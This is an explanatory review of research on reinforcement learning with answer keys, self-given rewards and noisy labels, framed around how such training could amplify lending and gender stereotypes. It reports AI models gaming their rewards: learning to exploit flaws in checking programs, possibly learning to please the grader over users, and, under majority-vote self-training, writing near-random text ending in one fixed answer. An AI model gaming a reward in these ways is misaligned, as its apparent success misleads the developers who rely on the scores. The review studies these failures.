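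To limit such costs, *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates a lender that explores only among applicants who are neither clear acceptances nor clear refusals. The lender grants loans to people in this uncertain band, within a fixed budget, and updates its model on the results. The simulations suggest that even small adjustments like this can change how fair the outcomes are without making the lender worse off. But the band depends on the model's estimate of each applicant's chances. In the crude example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the model gave nine-tenths of the applicants less than a 1 per cent chance of repaying, so none of them would fall within the band. A lender who suspects such errors has to make at least a few loans to people the model rates as very unlikely to repay.

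## Training experiments in which answers are checked against a key

Using a program to check a language model's answers against a key avoids two problems that arise with a bank's predictions, which can change the outcomes the bank learns from or leave some of them unseen. Experiments that do this can therefore isolate how reinforcement affects a model's patterns when the feedback is independent and nearly always right. Most use mathematics, where answer keys are plentiful.

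### Which format wins

Researchers have to know what a model learned during *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text, to tell what reinforcement has strengthened. Developers seldom publish that text, so for *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues pretrained most of the models on mathematical documents together with one or more collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. In TinyGSM, every solution is a Python function with the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code but puts it between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. These differences made it possible to tell which collection a model was imitating with a simple text search. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, mostly with PPO, on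 GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the format.

A small model that had seen all three formats soon switched to TinyGSM's format for nearly every answer, in less than one pass through the training problems. The switch coincided with the biggest rise in accuracy. Over the whole run, majority@64, which counts a problem as solved if the most common of 64 answers is correct, rose by about 5 per cent, while pass@64, which requires only one of the 64 to be correct, ended slightly lower. The model had become more reliable and less varied, as expected from the collapse argument.

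Models didn't always converge on the format that was most common at the start. One small model began with 62 per cent of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 per cent in TinyGSM's, but still converged on TinyGSM's, which was usually the most accurate format for models of this size. In a simple softmax policy, a modest lead in accuracy can also make up for a large deficit in frequency. With the same starting shares, if TinyGSM's solutions were right 22 per cent of the time, OpenMathInstruct1's 20 per cent, and the remaining answers never, the plain gradient would favour TinyGSM from the first step.

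In another run, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining text, from four passes over the collection to eight. The model started with similar shares of the two formats, and TinyGSM's solutions were again more accurate. But the loop reinforced OpenMathInstruct1's format until the model converged on it, even though the answer key was correct throughout. The model ended up less accurate than the one in the other run, and got worse near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode. Under the plain gradient, the model could converge on the less accurate format if the extra pretraining had made TinyGSM's lead in accuracy very small, or if OpenMathInstruct1's solutions improved faster during training.

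Model size also affected which format the model converged on. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same three collections converged on prose, even though prose had been its rarest format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems correctly in prose, whereas a small one depends on simple code. If so, the outcome depends on how much each format can improve during training, which can't be determined from its initial frequency and accuracy.

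Reinforcement also standardised details that had nothing to do with success. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, so it had no other format to choose. At first the model varied the kind of quotation marks around the description at the top of each function, but by the end it had settled on one kind. Python treats the two kinds alike, so training seems to have reinforced one of them merely because it appeared in correct solutions.

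The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting version, preserved some variety when its weight was 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001. The small model kept giving some answers in prose, its accuracy was about the same, and its pass@64 held steady. A weight of 0.001 worked no better than no penalty. Under GRPO, even the higher weight didn't prevent convergence on TinyGSM, possibly because GRPO applies the penalty in a different place.

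Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which the model trains on its own correct answers, restarting from the pretrained version each round. This shifted the formats only slightly, they think because of the restarts. It also improved accuracy less than PPO did. In one comparison, accuracy was still below 45 per cent after three rounds, whereas PPO had brought the same model to almost 60 per cent.

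These models are tiny by current standards, and a format is a more superficial pattern than a line of reasoning. The larger models lost formats but still solved more problems on other tests. After training on GSM8K, the larger model pretrained on all three collections improved from 33 to 44 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its pass@64 on problems from the AIME, a harder competition, rose from 25 to 38 per cent, although some of the older AIME problems may overlap with its pretraining data.

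### Whether the reward adds abilities

A model that gets more answers right may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. The trained models were far better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

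Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to see how this develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Other algorithms did no better at increasing the number of problems the model could solve. In a comparison of six, including GRPO, all finished between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent on pass@256.

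Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because a lower success rate on a hard problem can reduce pass@256 much more than pass@1. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once. If training cuts the success rate to 0.1 per cent, that chance drops to 23 per cent, but the problem's pass@1 falls by only 0.9 percentage points. A small improvement on an easier problem can outweigh that fall and raise the average pass@1.

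On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model, known as *distillation*, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more likely, while distillation can add new ones.

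The trained model's answers are less random, which explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made its sampling as random as the original model's, it still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is hard to reconcile with *Echo Chamber*, where that weight made no difference and a higher one helped, and with the theory, in which the penalty pulls a model back towards its original variety.

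Critics object that pass@k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which also requires valid written reasoning and often shows larger gains from RLVR. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by reading the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, since a program that passes all its tests is seldom a lucky guess. Guessing may exaggerate what the original models could do, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

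Another reply is that most RLVR runs are too short. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, which used much longer training, a KL penalty and periodic resets. ProRL reported solutions that sampling from the original model did not produce, and the largest gains were on problems where that model had performed poorly. They also cite work on theorem proving in which extra reward for unlikely correct answers widened the range of proofs a model could find. In Yue and colleagues' run, longer training lowered pass@256, so the benefit must also depend on what happens during the extra steps.

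Under ordinary RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first found the problems a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to a few of these and then ran GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by half a point on average, while this method raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. The result supports Yue and colleagues' view of distillation, because the new solutions came from the teacher, but it also shows that reinforcement can establish a pattern the model has only just acquired.

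In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the same model graded each new attempt for partial progress, using a human solution that the model being trained never saw. Rewarding partial progress raised both pass@1 and pass@k, so part of the limit that Yue and colleagues found may come from rewarding only the final answer.

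How much reinforcement can improve a model also depends on its pretraining. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used OLMo-2, whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training. Two of these versions each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of artificially generated arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent. The second version must have learned something useful before receiving any reward, but its initial score did not reflect this. Cai and colleagues also cite controlled studies that emphasise training on problems at the edge of a model's competence, which it solves occasionally.

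The disagreement is partly about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in a trivial sense it can already produce almost any proof. But if reinforcement raises a proof's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten, the model has in practice gained an ability. Yue and colleagues' evidence is strong for most of the training they examined, but it covers only solutions that turn up within a few hundred or a thousand attempts.

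AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the systems can't have copied them. But this doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because a finished system also relies on its pretraining and on searching while it works on a problem. To isolate the reward's contribution, researchers would have to give the same problem and the same amount of computing to the version from before reinforcement learning. Even that test wouldn't settle whether the model already had the ability, since the earlier version could fail because it was able to produce the proof but very unlikely to do so.

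### Training on wrong answers alone

If reinforcement narrows a model's answers, the rewards or the penalties could be responsible. Zhu and colleagues studied the two separately by training copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 competition problems with 8 attempts at each. One copy learned only from its correct answers, another only from its wrong ones, and others from both.

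| Learned from | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Right answers | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The copy that was penalized for wrong answers but never rewarded for right ones did almost as well on a single attempt as the copy trained with GRPO. It also kept all of the original model's pass@256 on MATH, while the copy rewarded only for right answers lost nearly 6 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and neighbouring rows differ in pass@256 by two or three of them, so the MATH results are better evidence. Entropy, the spread of the model's probability, stayed close to the original level with penalties alone and fell quickly with rewards alone.

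A second experiment tested whether training could bring out an ability the model was known to have. Qwen3-4B solves 94.5 per cent of the MATH problems on one attempt when using a mode that reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0 per cent and GRPO to 93.9. Rewards alone failed to improve it, and considerably lowered its score when it was allowed certain numbers of attempts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to rewards for correct answers reinforcing the way of answering that already dominated and suppressing a better one.

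These results favour the view that penalties preserve alternatives, at least for models that are already good at the task. The squeezing effect evidently did little damage here, as expected when the penalised answers are the model's own.

Small rewards for right answers are still useful. When Zhu and colleagues counted right answers at a tenth of their usual weight and wrong answers in full, the model matched the best pass@1 on MATH, 76.6 per cent, and lost only 0.2 points of pass@256. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a variant that hides the question from the model during the update. After 20 steps, the model reconsidered its own reasoning more than six times as often. Its accuracy rose quickly, but with continued penalties its answers became so long that they interfered with learning. Switching to ordinary training partway through worked better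 than ordinary training alone.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced accurate rewards with useless ones to see how much accuracy mattered. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. The first version of the study also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label and 13.8 points from rewarding the right format.

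The effect of random rewards depended on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, notes that Meta's Llama and the open model OLMo2 gained little from them or got worse. Most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to *clipping*, a limit on updates in PPO and GRPO. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent without exceeding 1, so the limit only blocks decreases. If random rewards push the token up and down equally often, its probability will tend to rise. For a token at 0.01, the limit applies in both directions. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. In Qwen's case,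 this included reasoning in code, which was correlated with correct answers.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which argues for this explanation, tested random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. On new problems that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this finding and investigates how the training makes Qwen switch from reasoning to recall.

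*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. Its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen's training, and it finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability. Mao and colleagues summarise the alternative as follows. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance, so random rewards harm it less and are more likely to improve it.

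Mao and colleagues then tested this alternative. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to train it on selected, task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of answers. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same ones. Memorised test questions can't easily explain the gains either, because the problems were artificially generated.

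Their best run of 16 raised the later version's accuracy from 13.5 to 80 per cent. Picking out that run requires knowing which answers are correct, so the averages are a better guide to what random rewards do. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Some runs still improved greatly if they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed close to where it had started when they removed it. The prompt had evidently brought out a way of answering that the random updates could then strengthen.

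Some of the gain may not require training. Shao's team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent over the standard prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official scores. They argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one given a few worked examples.

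*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the effect as an open question, since the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. More than one explanation could be right, because memorised answers and a habit of writing code are both patterns that a model may already have. In the feedback loop, a pattern can grow stronger even when the verdicts contain no evidence in its favour. Researchers who train a Qwen model and see its most common pattern take over therefore need a comparison with random rewards before they can attribute the change to the answer key. The same caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' gains on MATH, but less to the differences between their training methods, which all started from the same model.

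### What the grader accepts

Even an accurate key covers only part of what developers want. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. When Tu and colleagues tested models on factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained by reinforcement learning to reason, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6 per cent against 27.5), but only modestly accurate on the additional questions it attempted. Reinforcement isn't the only cause of this shift, since a Qwen model trained only to imitate another model's reasoning changed almost as much as one trained with rewards.

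A model can learn to exploit mistakes in the checking program if it happens to produce an exploit while sampling. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning these exploits even after researchers had primed it to use them, while Qwen models of similar size learned them more readily.

Reinforcement might also strengthen a more general tendency to please the grader. This would be hard to distinguish from a tendency to help users in an ordinary test, where the same answer satisfies both grader and users, so models with either tendency may behave identically. One way to tell them apart is to teach a model that its grader and its users want different things, and see whose preference it follows. If training did strengthen the tendency to please the grader, and the grader were a prejudiced hiring manager, the model might apply the manager's prejudice even to candidates unlike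 any in its training data.

### From formats to stereotypes

None of these studies measured whether an answer key strengthens a social bias. *Echo Chamber* has the closest structure, because its formats were different ways to reach the same correct answer, like postcode and income in the loan example. Researchers could adapt it by pretraining models on two collections of loan assessments, one reasoning from postcodes and the other from income and debts. They could then reward correct predictions and count how often the models use each kind of reasoning. Going by the mathematics experiments, a model might well settle on one kind, though not always the more accurate one.

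Counting how often a model relies on a stereotype would be harder than counting how often it uses a format. Researchers can check whether an answer contains a Python function, but a stereotype can influence a prediction without appearing in the written reasoning, which, as Tu and colleagues caution, may not match what the model computed. Researchers would have to change the applicant's postcode, keep everything else the same and see whether the prediction changed. Pass@k wouldn't help either, because a loan has only two outcomes, so a model that predicts each at least once will always be right at least once.

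Checking answers against a key would also work differently for stereotypes than for mathematics. If a mathematical method is poor, anyone can add problems on which it fails to the training set. A stereotype that is correct on average fails only on the exceptions, such as reliable borrowers from a postcode with many defaults. Training on wrong answers alone would penalise the stereotype in those cases, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this would leave other ways of assessing a borrower intact. But if the records contain few such borrowers, the penalties will be rare, however accurate the key is.

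## Training experiments in which the model supplies its own labels

Developers who lack correct labels sometimes let a model label its own training data, a method called *self-training*. The model can label new examples and then learn from them as if a person had labelled them. It can also answer each question several times and earn a reward for each answer that matches the majority vote. Either way, the same patterns produce the answer and the label.

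### A vote among ten answers

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested training in which the majority vote among a model's own answers serves as the label. Most of the experiments used 32 solutions to each question. After each update, the new version of the model generates the solutions for the next round's vote.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 12 six times, 15 three times and 20 once. The right answer is 15. Using the majority answer as the label rewards the six solutions that give 12 and penalises the three correct ones. The table shows the effect of one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1, assuming the model's probabilities match the answer frequencies in the ten attempts.

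| Answer | Before | After a reward from the vote | After a reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 60.0% | 68.9% | 51.8% |
| 15 (right) | 30.0% | 22.6% | 38.2% |
| 20 (wrong) | 10.0% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

If 12 had been correct, the majority vote and the answer key would have given the same rewards. The vote does harm only when the majority is wrong, but it then makes the wrong answer even more likely to win the next vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 2026) prove that if the majority answer to a question never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. Their proof uses a KL penalty measured from the latest version of the model. A penalty measured from the original version, with a weight of 1, would stop the wrong answer's probability at 80 per cent, but with the weight of 0.001 that Shafayat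 and colleagues used, the probability could still get close to 1.

### Gains followed by collapse

Training a model on the most common of its own answers can make that answer right more often, as well as making the model surer of the answers it already prefers. Greater certainty alone can raise accuracy on single attempts, because a model that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time may learn to give it every time, but it should not change which answer is most common. One early method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the test questions without showing it the correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the share of MATH-500 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was right from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent.

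Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on others. With two of the sets, training on the model's own majority-vote answers produced about the same peak accuracy as training on the true answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. That peak was 75 per cent of the final performance of the model trained on true answers, which was still improving.

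The rewards jumped just as the accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Under majority voting this is a perfect strategy, because all the attempts agree. (These gains, too, come from a model that improves even with random rewards, so some of them may not depend on the votes being right.)

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model and five kinds of self-given reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings they could find.

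They think the model's starting point mainly determines how long the gains last. If the answers a model is most confident in are usually right, reinforcing them helps. The training questions also matter. When a model trains on a long supply of hard questions, giving the same answer to every question is easier to learn than mathematics, and that answer earns a reward each time. But when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its attempts at nearly every problem soon agreed with each other. Those attempts all earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from, and its accuracy stayed high.

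Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three ways. They checked accuracy on a labelled 1 per cent of the data, which let them stop training at the right moment. They also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, which kept accuracy rising through three passes, even when they used the size of the majority to judge which problems were easy. Finally, they took all the labels from the original model before training began, so that later changes in the model couldn't alter them, and this was more stable and about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues are less keen on frozen labels, which they found were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but contributed much less of the update that true answers would have produced.

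### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The ten-answer example involves only one question, but real training adds up the updates from many questions and applies them to the same weights. Wilson and colleagues calculate that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions account for the rest.

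A wrong label does lasting damage only if other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction. If each of 256 questions contributes a push of one unit, the pushes add up to 256 units when they share a direction, but only about 16 when their directions are unrelated. Across five models, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from majority voting had almost no direction in common, while the updates from true answers shared one. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update from the votes would still have made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of them.

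The researchers tested the explanation by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. They scored the direction of each resulting update from 1 (the same as the update from true answers) to −1 (the opposite). When they reversed 20 per cent of the rewards at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. When they used this rule to reverse about 31 per cent, the score was −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from the right answers.

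An experiment by He and colleagues also suggests that a model improves on a question by training on other questions. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. But when they trained it on problems where the attempt with the highest reward was usually wrong, it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

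Majority votes are worse training labels than true answers, even when their errors cancel out. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label. The share of MATH-500 problems for which the model's majority answer was correct rose from 74.7 per cent to 77.2 per cent with votes and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Over nine steps, the errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were too short to reach the kind of collapse that He and colleagues saw.

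Errors caused by a stereotype wouldn't cancel out. If a model misjudges applicants from one postcode in the same way on hundreds of loan applications, the wrong votes all strengthen the same pattern. Wilson and colleagues expect an answer key to have its greatest advantage where mistakes recur across many questions, as with widely held misconceptions, but they didn't test this on social bias.

### Rewards for confident mistakes

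*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures three properties of self-given rewards. The first is *noise*, the average difference between the reward an answer gets and the reward it would get from an answer key. In the ten-answer example the noise is 0.9, because nine of the ten solutions, six wrong and three right, get the opposite of the reward they should. The second is how closely the rewards follow the model's own votes, and the third is whether the errors are more often rewards for wrong answers or missed rewards for right ones.

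One set of experiments separated the effects of the amount of noise in the rewards, the type of error, and whether the rewards depended on the model's own votes. It used generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorised and corrupted the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and eventually made it collapse. With the amount of noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards to the model's majority answer helped learning when that answer was right and harmed it when that answer was wrong.

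The next table compares sources of reward. The arithmetic results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the competition results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six tests.

| Source of reward | Arithmetic: average accuracy | Arithmetic: pass@16 | Competitions: average accuracy | Competitions: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.5% | 89.2% | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 93.2% | 95.5% | 38.9% | 55.5% |
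| Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Model judges its own answers | 48.3% | 70.6% | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Several models (RLER) | 71.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer raised average accuracy on arithmetic by 16 points, and random rewards gave no such gain. But it cut pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, by 29 points. The model ended up with almost the same score on one attempt as on sixteen, so it must have been giving nearly the same answer every time. Training with the answer key raised both scores, so the loss of alternative answers here came from the source of the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

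Tan and colleagues then repeated the arithmetic training with majority votes but used the answer key to correct some of the rewards. Correcting 10 per cent of the rewards for wrong answers raised the final accuracy from 57.6 to 66.6 per cent, correcting half raised it to 83.1, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0. With all of them corrected, no answer earned a reward when the majority was wrong, so the model was updated only on questions where the vote was right. Rewarding every right answer that the vote had missed, while leaving the rewards for wrong answers in place, raised accuracy only to 74.8 per cent.

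The proposed remedy, *reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards* (RLER), trains several copies of the model on different parts of the data and pools their answers. An answer's reward depends on whether it matches the pooled majority and on how common it is. When the copies' confidence is low, matching the majority has less weight in the reward, and the update uses fewer of the majority's solutions. After training, the developer merges the copies into one model. On the competition tests, RLER scored 37.5 per cent, compared with 35.3 for the best other method without an answer key and 38.9 for training with one. On arithmetic, it closed only about two-fifths of the gap between training on majority votes and training with the key. Because all the copies start from the same model, they can share mistakes, which pooling can't remove.

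Another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, detects when right answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods reduce the bias but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

### Labels made from the model's errors

Fixed labels, like labels chosen by vote, can reinforce a model's errors if they come from its own mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labelled with wrong answers the model had given earlier. It earned 149 per cent more reward than when trained on true answers, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. But its accuracy was 8 to 10 per cent lower, about the same as if it had been rewarded only for putting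 its answer in a box. With more than one attempt per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Earlier studies had found RLVR surprisingly robust to wrong labels. Shao and colleagues, whose random-reward experiments also used this model, reported that it gained almost as much from incorrect labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had sometimes failed to match the same answer in a different format. A fuller check removed 16.4 per cent of the labels, and Zhu and Kang used the rest.

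The disagreement comes partly from contamination and partly from different meanings of "noise". Zhu and Kang also discuss work by Lv and colleagues, in which a model improved greatly even with up to 40 per cent of its rewards reversed at random. With 40 per cent reversed, a right answer still earns a reward 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 40 per cent of the time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the general rule that noise mainly slows learning as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The predicted boundary, where the checker accepts both equally often, appeared in experiments on programming tasks. A label taken from the model's own error falls on the wrong side of this boundary, because it always rewards one wrong answer and never rewards the right one.

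A label's effect also depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. If the label is 7,341 and none of the model's attempts reaches that number, they all earn 0 and the model doesn't change. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such *inactive* labels with *active* ones, which they took from the model's wrong answers during training. They used 800 problems and a model that averaged 24.8 per cent on six mathematics tests before training.

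| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy with inactive labels | Accuracy with active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The few correct labels still improved the model a good deal when 90 per cent of the labels were inactive, but the model became worse than before training when 90 per cent were active. At 50 or 70 per cent, the kind of label made little difference, probably because the correct labels shared a direction and the wrong ones mostly didn't.

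*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used each model's most common wrong answer as the false label. In most of its tests, results stayed close to those with clean labels until more than 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. Results for Qwen models on mathematics and science stayed close even with 70 per cent wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse at 50 per cent. Zhu and Kang found no safe level of wrong labels, though they measured a loss of only 1.5 per cent when 10 per cent were wrong. So when few labels are wrong, the two sides differ mostly over whether a small loss matters.

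A model's majority answers can also be used to correct wrong training labels. Yang and colleagues replaced a label with the majority answer if that answer's share of the model's attempts was growing and it had usually been the majority answer in earlier rounds. With half the labels active and wrong, this raised accuracy from 35.5 to 41.9 per cent, while TTRL, which ignores the labels, reached 36.9 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the majority answers that the method selected were correct. The method relies on training with the correct labels to improve the majority answers before it uses them to replace any labels.

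### Outputs that become later training data

A model can end up labelling its own training data without anyone planning it, when people post its outputs online and developers later collect them along with human work. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied this before most of the reinforcement learning experiments. In each round of their setup, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k* more, and a new model trains on everything so far. They track a *bias statistic*, such as the share of people in cooking pictures that the model labels as women, and compare it with the share in the original human labels.

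Their bound depends on how faithfully a model reproduces its training data. Suppose the statistic for a model's outputs never differs from the statistic for its training data by more than δ. They prove that, however many rounds follow, it never differs from the original human labels by more than:

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

Once the loop has settled, the model's outputs are off by a constant amount *b*. If a share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the data comes from the model, the data are off by that share of *b*. The next model adds at most δ, so *b* is at most *bk*/(*m* + *k*) + δ, which rearranges to the bound *b* ≤ δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. If δ is 1 percentage point and the model labels half of the new data, the bias can grow by at most 2 points. If the model labels 80 per cent, the limit is 5 points.

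Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of pictures of female health workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likeliest label labels every one of them a nurse. If the dataset doubles in size with new pictures labelled this way, the share of nurses rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that samples its labels labels a random two-thirds of them nurses, so the share stays at 67 per cent. But sampling is right on only 56 per cent of the pictures, against 67 per cent for always answering "nurse", so a developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the one that amplifies the bias.

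In the first of three experiments, an image classifier was trained on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds with 80 per cent model-labelled data, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier chose its top-ranked label for each picture instead of sampling, but classifiers that fit their training data closely often reproduce its mix of labels, much as sampling would.

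The second experiment used pictures of people doing various activities. For activities that the human labels linked with women, 70 per cent of the people were labelled female, but the first model predicted female for 90 per cent. This makes δ 20 points, so the bound is useless here, since even adding twice δ to 70 per cent gives 110 per cent. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female 97 per cent of the time when it labelled 80 per cent of the new data, and 95 per cent of the time when it labelled half. For activities with a male majority, its predictions became more male. This is direct evidence that a loop can amplify a gender stereotype, although the researchers simulated the loop and didn't observe one online.

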